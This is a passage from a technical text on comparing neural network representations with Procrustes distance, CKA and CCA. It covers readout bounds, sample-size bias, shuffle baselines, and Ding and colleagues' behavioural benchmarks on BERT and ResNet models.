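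In the worked example, w = (1, 0) reads out brightness. The first network's outputs are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the second's are 1, −1, 0 and 0. They differ by √2, about 1.41, which is within the limit of 2. The exact limit for any w of length one is the largest singular value of the residual matrix, which is also √2 here. This singular value is much smaller than d when the residual is spread over many directions, as in the monolingual language models.

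The guarantee is weak for information in weak directions, because reading it out takes large weights. To produce an output of norm 1 from a direction with strength σ, the weights must have length at least 1/σ, so the limit on the error is d/σ. For matrices of norm 1 at distance 0.1, this limit exceeds the output itself in any direction with less than 1% of the variance, and the second network could lack such a direction entirely.

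A small total error also doesn't rule out a large error on a single input. Suppose two networks respond to 10,000 inputs with vectors of length one, and their responses are identical except on one input, where they point in opposite directions. After division by the norms, the Procrustes distance is about 0.02 and the cosine is 0.9998. Yet on that input, a readout aligned with one network's response would give 1 for that network and −1 for the other.

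The residuals give a more useful limit for each input. The two outputs for input i differ by at most r_i ||w||, by the same argument applied to one row. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by whether its score, the output plus a constant, is positive. Its counterpart chooses the same label for every input whose score is further from zero than r_i ||w||. Inputs with scores closer to zero may change label.

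### CKA as average agreement between readouts

Harvey and colleagues derived an interpretation of CKA in terms of readouts. They fit a separate readout to each network for the same target and compare the outputs, rather than carrying weights from one network to the other.

Let z be a vector with one target value per input, and let both activation matrices be centred. For X, the researcher chooses the weights w that maximise

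(1/m) z^T Xw − ½ w^T G w.

The first term rewards outputs that match the target, and the second penalises the readout through a matrix G = aC + bI, where C = X^T X/m. The number a sets the penalty on strong outputs and b the penalty on large weights. Setting a = 1 and b > 0 gives ridge regression, a standard form of regression that discourages large weights. The best weights are w\* = G^{−1}X^T z/m, so the outputs are

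Xw\* = K̃_X z, where K̃_X = XG^{−1}X^T/m.

The same steps for Y give weights v\* and outputs K̃_Y z. The dot product of the two sets of outputs is z^T K̃_X K̃_Y z. If the target values are random and uncorrelated across inputs, with variance 1, then E[zz^T] = I and the average dot product is tr(K̃_X K̃_Y). Dividing by the average sizes of the outputs in the same way turns it into a cosine between K̃_X and K̃_Y. When G = bI, these matrices are multiples of the ordinary Gram matrices, and the cosine is linear CKA. When G = C, it is the average squared canonical correlation.

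CKA gives more weight to strong directions because of its penalty. With G = bI, the outputs are proportional to XX^T z, so each pattern in the target is multiplied by the square of its strength. In the worked example, the first network multiplies the brightness pattern by 8 and the shape pattern by 2, and the second does the reverse. The two networks' outputs agree in direction for each pattern but differ greatly in size, so the CKA score is only 32/68. Ordinary least squares, which corresponds to CCA, would recover both patterns perfectly from either network, so the CCA score is 1.

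CKA describes the average agreement between readouts fitted separately with a particular penalty, whereas the Procrustes limit applies to every linear readout and its rotated counterpart.

### Bounds on the average difference between readouts

Harvey and colleagues also connect the Procrustes distance to separately fitted readouts. Under the same conditions, centred activations and targets with E[zz^T] = I, the average squared difference between the outputs is

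E||Xw\* − Yv\*||² = ||K̃_X − K̃_Y||².

This is a squared difference between Gram matrices, so the bounds given earlier apply to the Procrustes distance d between X̃ = XG^{−1/2}/√m and the corresponding Ỹ, with each G computed from its own network. For ridge regression, X̃ is a partially whitened version of X, so the distance between the original activations does not give the bounds. If G = bI with b = ||X||²/m for the first network and ||Y||²/m for the second, the matrices become X/||X|| and Y/||Y||, and d is the usual distance at norm 1. In that case

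d⁴/R ≤ E||Xw\* − Yv\*||² ≤ (4d² − d⁴)/R.

For other choices of G, the 4 becomes 2(tr K̃_X + tr K̃_Y). R is again the participation ratio, now of K̃_X − K̃_Y, and estimates how many directions the difference occupies. R is close to 1 if one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, and equals k if k eigenvalues have equal size and the rest are zero. At norm 1 the eigenvalues of the difference sum to zero, so some are positive and some are negative, and R is at least 2.

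The upper bound shows that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference. The converse requires a low R, because the lower bound only gives d² ≤ √R × √(E||Xw\* − Yv\*||²). The average difference is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, while d² can be as large as the sum of their absolute values. If there are many small eigenvalues, their absolute values can have a large sum even though their squares add up to almost zero.

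The table applies the bounds to three of the earlier cases, at norm 1. The last column gives the average squared size of the outputs, which is the same for both networks.

| Case | d² | R | Lower bound | Average squared difference | Upper bound | Average squared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Strengths exchanged | 0.40 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| C. One strong pattern shared | 1.00 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
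| D. 900 weak patterns shared | 0.20 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.011 |

In case C, the readouts differ very little although the Procrustes distance is large. The difference between the networks is spread over 100 directions, each too weak to affect the outputs much under this penalty. In case D, the average difference is also small in absolute terms, but it is almost twice the average squared output, so the readouts largely disagree. The bounds apply to absolute differences, so a researcher should compare those differences with the size of the outputs before concluding that two networks support the same readouts.

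The condition E[zz^T] = I is also restrictive because it makes the target values of two nearly identical photographs uncorrelated, whereas most real tasks give similar inputs similar values. Harvey and colleagues show that for other targets the average dot product becomes tr(K̃_X K_z K̃_Y), where K_z = E[zz^T] describes which inputs tend to have similar targets. A researcher who cares about particular tasks can use this formula, or fit readouts for those tasks and compare their outputs.

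## How many inputs are needed and what counts as a small distance

Researchers measure the Procrustes distance on a limited sample of inputs, but they usually want to know how far apart two networks are over all the inputs they might receive. Williams and colleagues therefore treat the distance on m inputs as an estimate of the distance over the whole input distribution. This estimate is too low on average because the rotation also fits chance patterns in the sample. With few inputs, this can make unrelated networks look similar.

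### Why a rotation fits noise

With only two photographs, the distance is always zero, whatever the networks have learned. After centring, each network's activations are two opposite points, and after scaling to norm 1, a rotation can lay any such pair exactly over any other. More photographs make the fit harder, but the rotation is very flexible, with 294,528 adjustable angles for a layer of 768 neurons.

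The effect is easiest to calculate for two networks with nothing in common. Let every entry of X and Y be an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all possible inputs, the Procrustes cosine is 0 and the distance at norm 1 is √2. On a sample of m inputs, each entry of X^T Y is a sum of m random products, so it has mean 0 but a typical size of √m. When m is much larger than n, random matrix theory gives the singular values of such a matrix. They spread between 0 and 2√(mn), and their mean is 8/(3π) × √(mn), or about 0.85√(mn). There are n of them, so the nuclear norm is about 0.85n√(mn). Dividing by ||X|| ||Y||, which is about mn, gives

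chance cosine ≈ 0.85√(n/m).

For 768 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.24. Linear CKA is less affected. The same calculation with squared norms gives a chance value of n/(m + n), which is about 0.07 here.

Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025) derived the distribution of these singular values for any ratio of inputs to neurons in *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices*. When there are far fewer inputs than neurons, the m nonzero singular values cluster near n. Their sum is about mn, the same as ||X|| ||Y||, so the cosine approaches 1. Averaging the singular values over the full distribution gives a chance cosine of 1 − m/(4n) when m is at most n. The table shows the results for two unrelated networks with 768 neurons each.

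| Inputs | Procrustes cosine | Procrustes distance at norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 768 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 1.36 |
| All possible inputs | 0 | 1.41 |

The value for 10,000 inputs is slightly below 0.24 because the simpler formula is an approximation.

Real activations usually have a lower chance cosine than the table shows, because a few directions hold most of their variance. If 50 equally strong directions held nearly all of it, 50 would replace 768 in the formula, and the chance cosine for 10,000 inputs would be 0.06. The table therefore shows how large the problem can be, but subtracting its values from a measured cosine would not be a valid correction.

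The same theory helps identify which parts of the alignment rotation are reliable. With many inputs, chance alone produces singular values of X^T Y up to about 2√(mn) in the Gaussian case. (Swain and colleagues simplify their exact formula to √(3mn/2), but its limit is 2√(mn).) For 10,000 inputs and 768 neurons, that is about 5,500, whereas a direction of variance 1 that both networks share perfectly would have a singular value of 10,000. In directions whose singular values are below the chance level, the rotation may be fitting noise.

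### How quickly the distance settles

Williams and colleagues tested how sample size affects several distances, using activations from the last layer before average pooling in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Distances that ignore more kinds of transformation needed more inputs to settle. Of those tested, permutation matching ignores the fewest, followed by the Procrustes distance, partially whitened CCA and full CCA.

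The Gaussian example explains much of this order. A permutation can only pair whole neurons. With 10,000 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons is typically about 0.01, and the best of 768 candidates reaches only about 0.03. The chance cosine for permutation matching therefore cannot be much above 0.03, compared with 0.23 for a rotation. CCA ignores how much variance each direction holds, so its chance value depends on all n directions, even when most hold almost none.

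The flattened convolutional distance, which lets the rotation mix positions as well as channels, was still increasing at 10,000 images, the full test set. The version that rotates only the channels approached its final value with fewer images. For a layer with a 4 by 4 grid and 256 channels, flattening gives 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns, while the channel-only version stacks the positions to give 160,000 rows and 256 columns. Activations at different positions in the same image are not independent, so the extra rows help less than independent samples would.

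To check whether the sample is large enough for a given pair of networks, a researcher can scale each representation matrix to norm 1 and compute the distance on a quarter of the inputs, on half of them and on all of them. If the distance is still rising between half and all of the inputs, the sample is too small. The scaling matters because the unscaled distance grows with the number of inputs even when nothing else changes.

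### How large the error can be

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* analyses the error mathematically. It calls the usual calculation the plug-in estimator because it puts sample averages into a formula defined for the whole distribution. The formula uses the norms of the two representations and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of their cross-covariance matrix, which is X^T Y/m for centred data. The norms of the representations are easy to estimate, but the estimate of the nuclear norm is biased upwards because random errors in a matrix increase the sum of its singular values on average.

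The paper gives two worst-case results about the squared distance per input, divided by the number of neurons. Both assume that no row of activations is longer than B√n for some constant B.

- **Upper bound:** with high probability, the error is at most about 2B²n√(log(2n)/m), plus smaller terms.
- **Bad example:** when the neurons of both networks are independent and switch at random between B and −B, the error is about (16B²/3π)√(n/m).

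In both results, halving the error takes four times as many inputs. To keep the same error when the number of neurons doubles, the upper bound requires four times as many inputs, but the bad example requires only twice as many. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

The upper bound is too loose to use in practice. For 768 neurons and 10,000 inputs, it allows an error of about 42B², although the quantity cannot exceed 2B². The bad example is more useful for planning, and simulations in the paper match it closely. It leads to the same chance cosine as the Gaussian case, 0.85√(n/m). For 768 neurons, keeping this cosine below 0.1 takes about 55,000 inputs, or 72 per neuron, and keeping it below 0.05 takes about 220,000.

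### An estimator with less bias

The same paper proposes a moment-based estimator to replace the biased estimate of the nuclear norm when more inputs are not available.

1. Let C be the true cross-covariance matrix, and let λ_1, …, λ_n be the eigenvalues of CC^T. These are the squares of the singular values of C, so the nuclear norm is the sum of the √λ_i.
2. Approximate the square root by a polynomial, γ_0 + γ_1λ + … + γ_Pλ^P. The nuclear norm then becomes a weighted combination of the sums Σλ_i, Σλ_i² and so on, which are called moments.
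3. Estimate each moment from products of responses to different inputs. For example, for two separate inputs a and b, the product (x_a · x_b)(y_a · y_b) equals Σλ_i on average. Because a and b are independent, their random errors cancel on average instead of being squared.
4. Choose the coefficients γ to minimise the sum of the variance and the largest possible squared bias, subject to a limit on bias that the user sets.

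The limit on bias controls a trade-off between bias and variance. Raising the polynomial's degree reduces bias because the polynomial follows the square root more closely, but it increases variance because the estimator then relies on high moments, whose estimates vary greatly from sample to sample. The plug-in estimator has low variance and high bias, so it gives similar answers on repeated samples even when all of them are wrong.

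In simulations, the plug-in estimator overstated the cosine most when the true value was low. The moment-based estimator stayed close to the true value across the range, but its estimates varied more. Its 95% confidence intervals, which allow for both variance and the largest possible bias, missed the true value in only 2.3% of simulations.

The researchers then used seven recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Each recording covered 2,800 photographs shown twice. They selected the 80 neurons with the clearest signals in each recording and compared groups of 40.

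| Comparison | True cosine | Plug-in estimator | Moment-based estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different neurons, different photographs (400 each) | 0 | Too high | Close to 0 |
| Same neurons, two showings of 400 photographs | 1 | Close to 1 | Too low, with intervals covering nearly the whole range |
| Different neurons, same 400 photographs | Unknown | Higher than the moment-based estimate | Near 0.5, with very wide intervals |
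| Different neurons, all 2,800 photographs | Unknown | Not the focus of the test | Probably between 0.25 and 0.75 |

The moment-based estimator is therefore most useful for showing that two representations are not similar. It is poorly suited to confirming that they are nearly identical, at least with noisy recordings of this size.

For artificial networks, the researchers obtained an accurate reference value by using 432,064 photographs to compare 100 neurons from the second-to-last layer of two versions of ResNet-50, an image network. On small samples, the plug-in estimator overestimated the similarity by up to a factor of three, and its error shrank slowly as they added photographs. The moment-based estimator had little bias even on the smallest samples.

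They also drew 1,000 different sets of 100 neurons and measured the plug-in bias with 50 photographs. The bias was somewhat smaller for sets whose variance was spread over more directions (correlation −0.31). In the Gaussian example with unrelated networks, spreading the variance over more directions increases the bias. A correction based only on the number of active directions would therefore be unreliable, and differences in dimensionality could produce apparent differences in similarity between groups of networks.

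For artificial networks, running more inputs is usually simpler than changing the estimator. The moment-based estimator is more useful for brain recordings, where each additional input takes experimental time.

### Comparing the distance with shuffled inputs

When both matrices have norm 1, a distance of 0.6 could be strong evidence of similarity with 100,000 inputs and no evidence with 500. To find the distance expected by chance, the researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that the response to one photograph is paired with the response to another, then fits a new rotation and computes the distance again. Shuffling removes the correspondence between the two networks but leaves each network's own cloud of points unchanged, including its width and the relative strength of its directions.

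Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a general procedure and recommend at least 200 shuffles. With k shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled distances no larger than the observed one) / (k + 1).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The Procrustes distance requires a new singular value decomposition for each shuffle, so the test takes more computation than with CKA, where a shuffle only rearranges a Gram matrix.

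The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If several sentences come from the same document, shuffling them freely breaks up the group and may give a wrong baseline, so the shuffle should keep such groups intact. Likewise, when convolutional positions are stacked as rows, the researcher should shuffle whole photographs and leave the positions within each photograph in order.

Choosing the best match among many layers creates another bias. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance similarities will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the search for every shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers of one model and finding the best-matching pair. They then compare the observed best match with these shuffled best matches.

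They also define a calibrated score, which is 0 at the chance threshold and 1 for a perfect match. For a raw score s with a maximum of 1 and a threshold τ, it is

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

At the 5% level, τ is roughly the value that the top 5% of shuffled scores exceed. For Procrustes, the raw score is 1 − d/||Y||. Substituting this into the formula cancels ||Y|| and leaves 1 − d/d_τ, where d_τ is the distance at the threshold. If the threshold distance is 1.24 and the observed distance is 0.93, the calibrated score is 0.25, meaning the observed distance is 25% below the threshold.

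### What calibration did to a reported trend

Gröger and colleagues used this procedure to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. The test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions and took the best match over all pairs of layers. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth both raise chance similarity.

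Gröger and colleagues tested Procrustes on a smaller set of 12 language models and four image models because it takes a lot of computation. After calibration, the correlation between the Procrustes score and the language model's capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For linear CKA, on the full set of 204 pairs, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, for a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging.

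The number of neurons per input (n/m) in these comparisons ranged from 0.19 to 8. For unrelated Gaussian networks, increasing n/m over that range would by itself raise the Procrustes cosine from 0.36 to 0.97, so the uncalibrated trend is weak evidence of convergence. Gröger and colleagues say that the chance value for Procrustes grows in proportion to n/m, as it does for CKA. But the chance value of the Procrustes cosine grows with √(n/m) when inputs outnumber neurons, so the problem is worse than they suggest.

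However, calibration corrects only the zero point of the scale. Suppose each neuron in one Gaussian network has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in another. With ample inputs, the distance between the networks is 1.00 and the chance distance is 1.41, so the calibrated score is 0.29. With far fewer inputs than neurons, both distances are close to zero, but the first is 87% of the second, so the calibrated score is only 0.13, even though the networks are just as similar. Calibration may therefore have lowered the scores of the widest models too much, which would hide part of any real trend. Repeating the test with many more inputs would distinguish between the two explanations.

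Statistical significance is also a low standard. All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance at the 5% level, on both the global and the neighbourhood measures with reported p-values. Two networks that process the same inputs will almost always share something, so a small p-value rules out a complete lack of relationship but doesn't mean the distance is small.

### Comparing the distance with other random seeds

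The distance between networks that differ only in their random seed is a more demanding reference, and it shows how much variation ordinary training produces. Ding and colleagues use such networks to test distance measures against the networks' behaviour.

Suppose the distance between two copies of a network trained from different seeds is 0.40, and the chance distance is 1.24. If a change to the training data gives a distance of 0.43, the change has had little effect beyond the variation between seeds. A distance of 0.90 would be well outside that variation, though still below chance. These distances are comparable only if they use the same inputs, layer and preparation. If the networks differ in width, their chance distances will differ, so each comparison needs its own shuffled baseline.

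One pair of seeds isn't enough, because the distance varies from pair to pair. Five seeds give ten pairs, but the ten distances aren't independent. Each network appears in four of them, so one unusual network can affect all four.

### Measuring on held-out inputs

Another way to detect overfitting is to fit the rotation on one half of the inputs and measure the distance on the other half. The researcher subtracts the means of the first half from both halves, finds Q from the first, and computes ||X − YQ|| on the second without refitting. The nuclear norm formula doesn't work on the second half because it assumes the best rotation for that half instead of Q. The held-out cosine, tr(X^T YQ)/(||X|| ||Y||), can be negative.

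For the unrelated networks with 768 neurons, fitting on 5,000 inputs gives a cosine of about 0.33 on those inputs. On the other 5,000, the cosine is zero to within about 0.001, because the rotation had fitted only noise.

The usual calculation measures the cosine on the same inputs used to fit the rotation, which makes it too high on average. Measuring it on held-out inputs makes it too low on average, because a rotation fitted to a sample can do no better on the whole distribution than the ideal rotation. The true value usually lies between the two, and a small gap between them shows that there are enough inputs.

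The held-out cosine can be biased far downward when Q is fitted on few inputs. Suppose one network is an exact rotated copy of another, with 768 equally strong directions, and a researcher fits Q on 250 inputs. After centring, these inputs determine the rotation in only 249 directions. The cosine is 1 on the fitting inputs but about 0.32 on new ones, although the true distance is zero. A low held-out cosine is therefore evidence of a real difference only if the fitting half is large enough. For researchers who want to use Q to map new vectors between models, the held-out error is the relevant one regardless of the true distance.

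### Reporting an interval

The usual way to obtain a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws inputs from the sample with replacement and recomputes the result. This works badly for the ordinary Procrustes distance. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original inputs, so the rotation has fewer distinct inputs to fit and the bias increases. For the unrelated networks with 10,000 inputs, the cosine is 0.23 on the original sample but about 0.33 on bootstrap samples. The resulting interval would be narrow and exclude the true value, 0.

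The bootstrap is more suitable for the held-out distance. The researcher keeps Q fixed and resamples only the inputs in the second half. The interval then describes how well this rotation works on new inputs, not the distance under the best possible rotation, for which the moment-based estimator provides intervals that allow for bias.

Intervals over inputs also leave out variation between training runs. Even a precise distance between two networks is weak evidence about how their designs differ if other seeds would give a different value. A study that compares designs should therefore report the spread over seeds separately, along with the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the shuffled baseline.

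## Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's test against network behaviour

The popular measures of 2021 rested on different intuitions about what should count as similar. Ding and colleagues proposed judging them by network behaviour, because even a precise distance between two networks is of little use if it is unrelated to what the networks do. They adapted their criteria from statistical testing, where a good test detects real effects and rarely gives false alarms. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that alter a network's behaviour, and specific if it is unaffected by changes that do not.

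They applied this standard to the Procrustes distance, linear CKA and three summaries of CCA, including PWCCA. Their language networks were BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons, and BERT medium, which has 8 layers of 512. Their image network was ResNet-14, trained on CIFAR-10.

### Two first tests

The first test concerned specificity. Networks of the same design make very similar predictions on familiar data even with different random seeds, so their matching layers should be close. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT base networks that differed only in their seeds. To see whether changing the seed affects the distance more than changing the depth, they compared every layer of one network in each pair with every layer of both networks, and averaged the results over the pairs.

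Under PWCCA, changing the seed mattered more than changing the layer. Layer 7 was further from layer 7 of a network trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other network than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. The Procrustes distance had some specificity, but less than CKA, and distinguished layers only when they were at least four or five apart.

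The second test measured sensitivity. It built on the earlier experiment in which deleting the weakest principal components from BERT's last layer lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier. Before any deletion, this probing accuracy was 80% on the SST-2 dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Ding and colleagues called a deletion detectable once the distance between the full and reduced representations exceeded the average distance between representations from two seeds.

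| Measure | Difference in depth that outweighs a change of seed | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 3 layers | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | 4 to 5 layers | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | None (for layer 7) | About 55% | 75% |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is consistent with the fact that CKA weights strong directions heavily. The Procrustes distance came second on both tests, while CKA and PWCCA each came first on one and last on the other.

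In the deletion test, the Procrustes distance depends only on how much variance the deletion removes, regardless of the effect on the classifier's accuracy. For matrices of norm 1, the Procrustes cosine between a representation and its reduced copy is √s, where s is the share of the variance that remains. If a task relied on the weakest directions, the classifier could lose most of its accuracy before any deletion became detectable.

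### The benchmark procedure

The first tests assume that a change of seed is unimportant and that deleting components is important. To replace these assumptions with measurements, Ding and colleagues assigned each representation a number that describes behaviour. This was either its probing accuracy or the accuracy of the whole network on unusual inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
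2. Choose the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each representation, compute the difference in accuracy from the reference and the distance from the reference.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the accuracy differences and the distances.

For example, suppose the reference has an accuracy of 80% and the set contains four other networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Difference from reference | Distance from reference |
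|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 1 point | 0.30 |
| B | 77% | 3 points | 0.45 |
| C | 75% | 5 points | 0.40 |
| D | 70% | 10 points | 0.70 |

The two orderings differ only in the order of B and C. Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, is 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. Both depend only on order, so squaring the distance, as Ding and colleagues do, doesn't change them.

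The test uses the most accurate representation as the reference because inaccurate networks can fail in different ways. Two networks with 60% accuracy may be further from each other than either is from the best network. If one of them were the reference, the other could have the largest distance from it despite having the same accuracy.

The procedure rewards a measure for responding to the seed whenever the seed affects accuracy. Even a good measure should score well below 1, because it has to reflect every important difference between networks, while each accuracy score covers only one kind of behaviour. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that did consistently well across many behaviours.

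### Results on the four benchmarks

The layer-depth benchmark uses all 12 layers of ten BERT base networks with different seeds. The classifiers predict either sentiment or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The image version uses all 14 layers of five ResNet-14 networks, and its classifiers identify either 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) or house numbers (SVHN).

The component-deletion benchmark uses the same ten BERT base networks at 14 levels of deletion, from none of the 768 components to all but one. Ding and colleagues repeated it for each of layers 8 to 12 and averaged the results.

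The other two benchmarks measure the accuracy of whole networks on inputs unlike their training data. One uses BERT networks that differ only in the seed for fine-tuning, the final stage of training on a particular task. The other, which Ding and colleagues call a challenge set, varies the seeds for all of training. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on | Size | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
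|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth, BERT base | QNLI | 120 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer depth, BERT base | SST-2 | 120 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Component deletion, BERT base | SST-2 | 140 × 5 layers | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | HANS | 100 × 12 layers | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Challenge set, BERT medium | Antonymy | 100 × 8 layers | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
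| Challenge set, BERT medium | Numerical | 100 × 8 layers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| **Language average** | | | **0.580** | **0.557** | **0.544** |
| Layer depth, ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 | 70 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Layer depth, ResNet-14 | SVHN | 70 | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Challenge set, ResNet-14 | CIFAR-10C | 100 × 14 layers × 19 corruptions | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |
| **Vision average** | | | **0.303** | **0.312** | – |

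PWCCA has no vision scores because the image layers had more neurons than there were input images.

The CIFAR-10C row differs from the paper's main table, which swaps two numbers. The main table lists Spearman and Kendall correlations of 0.060 and 0.057 for Procrustes, and 0.041 and 0.038 for CKA. The appendix, which lists all 19 corruptions separately, shows that 0.057 is the Spearman correlation for CKA and 0.041 is the Kendall correlation for Procrustes. The correction raises CKA's vision average from 0.307 to 0.312.

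The Procrustes distance leads only on Antonymy and CIFAR-10C, where every measure does badly, but it is never far behind the best measure. Its largest shortfall is 0.051, on the Numerical test, and elsewhere it is within 0.022 of the leader. By contrast, CKA trails by 0.119 on component deletion and 0.106 on HANS, and PWCCA trails by 0.113 on QNLI.

Procrustes keeps its small lead in the language average if the layer-depth benchmark and the challenge set are counted once instead of twice. The four benchmarks then average 0.61 for Procrustes, 0.59 for PWCCA and 0.57 for CKA, which moves PWCCA ahead of CKA. For images, the leader depends on the type of correlation. With Kendall's correlation, Procrustes leads on all three tests, with a corrected average of 0.230 against 0.217 for CKA.

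### Fine-tuning seeds and the HANS test

For the fine-tuning benchmark, Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT base that McCoy and colleagues had released. All started from the same pretrained network and were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences but differed greatly on HANS, a test designed to detect networks that rely on shared words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. On sentence pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

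Ding and colleagues recorded the activations on ordinary sentences, not on HANS, but copies further from the reference still tended to differ more from it in HANS accuracy. The researchers conclude that the measures can detect differences in behaviour on unusual inputs without access to those inputs. But the procedure uses HANS accuracy to choose the reference, so a researcher without HANS could see that two copies differ but wouldn't know which was better or which to use as the reference.

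The result also limits what can be concluded from the first specificity test, which treated any sensitivity to the seed as a fault, because some of the variation between seeds corresponds to real differences in behaviour. PWCCA, which did worst on the specificity test, does better here than Procrustes or CKA.

The scores vary by layer. The table includes mean CCA, which Ding and colleagues report only in their appendix.

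| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 | 0.662 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.581 |

All four measures are almost equal at layer 7. CKA then falls sharply, and its low average comes largely from the later layers.

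Ding and colleagues tested whether the differences between measures were statistically significant by resampling. They drew 100 networks with replacement, chose a new reference from the sample and recomputed the correlations, repeating this 2,000 times for each layer. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA scored significantly higher than Procrustes, and Procrustes scored significantly higher than CKA. In earlier layers, only some of the differences were significant. Ding and colleagues did not test the ranking of the measures for significance on any other benchmark.

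Mean CCA also does better than the main text suggests. Its scores in the appendix average about 0.54 over the six language tests, the same as PWCCA's. Ding and colleagues leave mean CCA out of the main text because they found that PWCCA performs far better, but PWCCA has a large advantage only on component deletion, where it scores 0.870 against 0.753. Some of the p-values for mean CCA are inconsistent with the signs of its correlations, so this comparison is less certain than the others.

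The representations in the HANS test may also be easy to align, because the 100 copies started from the same weights and their neurons may still correspond after fine-tuning. An entry-by-entry distance with no rotation might have done nearly as well as Procrustes, but Ding and colleagues did not test one.

### The challenge sets

The language challenge set contains 100 BERT medium networks, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. They were fine-tuned on the same kind of task as the HANS networks. The Antonymy test uses sentence pairs that contradict each other because one contains an antonym of a word in the other, and the Numerical test requires reasoning about quantities.

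The image challenge set contains 100 ResNet-14 networks trained from different random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs varied little across the networks, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. It varied much more on CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the photographs, such as noise, blur and fog.

No measure did well on either set. For Procrustes, the correlation on CIFAR-10C ranged from 0.171 for one type of noise to −0.225 for changes in contrast. A negative correlation means that networks at a greater Procrustes distance from the reference tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

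Ding and colleagues say in their introduction that no measure did statistically better than chance on the challenge set. The p-values in their appendix support this for most layers on the Numerical test, but on the Antonymy test the Procrustes correlation is significant at the 5% level in seven of eight layers. However, the p-values were calculated as if the 100 networks were independent, when each group of ten shares a pretrained network. If the set held only about as much information as ten independent networks, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.56 to be significant. The Antonymy result is therefore weak evidence of a relationship.

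Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. Accuracy varied less than on HANS, which makes any relationship harder to find, and it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together. The second reason cannot explain the image result, because those networks had only one stage of training. Another possibility is that separately trained networks differ in many ways that don't affect the behaviour being tested, and these differences make the relevant ones harder to detect.

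The code for the benchmarks, *sim metric*, comes with precomputed activations and accuracy scores, so other researchers can add new measures. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tested a version of CKA that combines all eight layers of each BERT medium network. It reached a Spearman correlation of 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on Numerical. (Their table appears to swap the Spearman and Kendall headings, since its Procrustes scores match the original paper only if the headings are exchanged.)

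Part of this gain may come from no longer averaging over weak layers. On Antonymy, the best single-layer result among the three main measures was 0.346, for PWCCA at layer 6, which is still lower than the combined measure's score. On Numerical, ordinary CKA reached 0.260 at layer 6, which is higher than the combined measure's score. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the single-layer measures, but the comparison suggests that combining layers helped more on Antonymy than on Numerical.

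### Limits of the design

The benchmarks contain 30,480 examples, of which 26,600 belong to the CIFAR-10C test, but all the examples come from only about 310 networks. The networks are small BERT and ResNet models. Each comparison is between networks of the same design, so the results provide no evidence about comparisons between networks of different widths or architectures.

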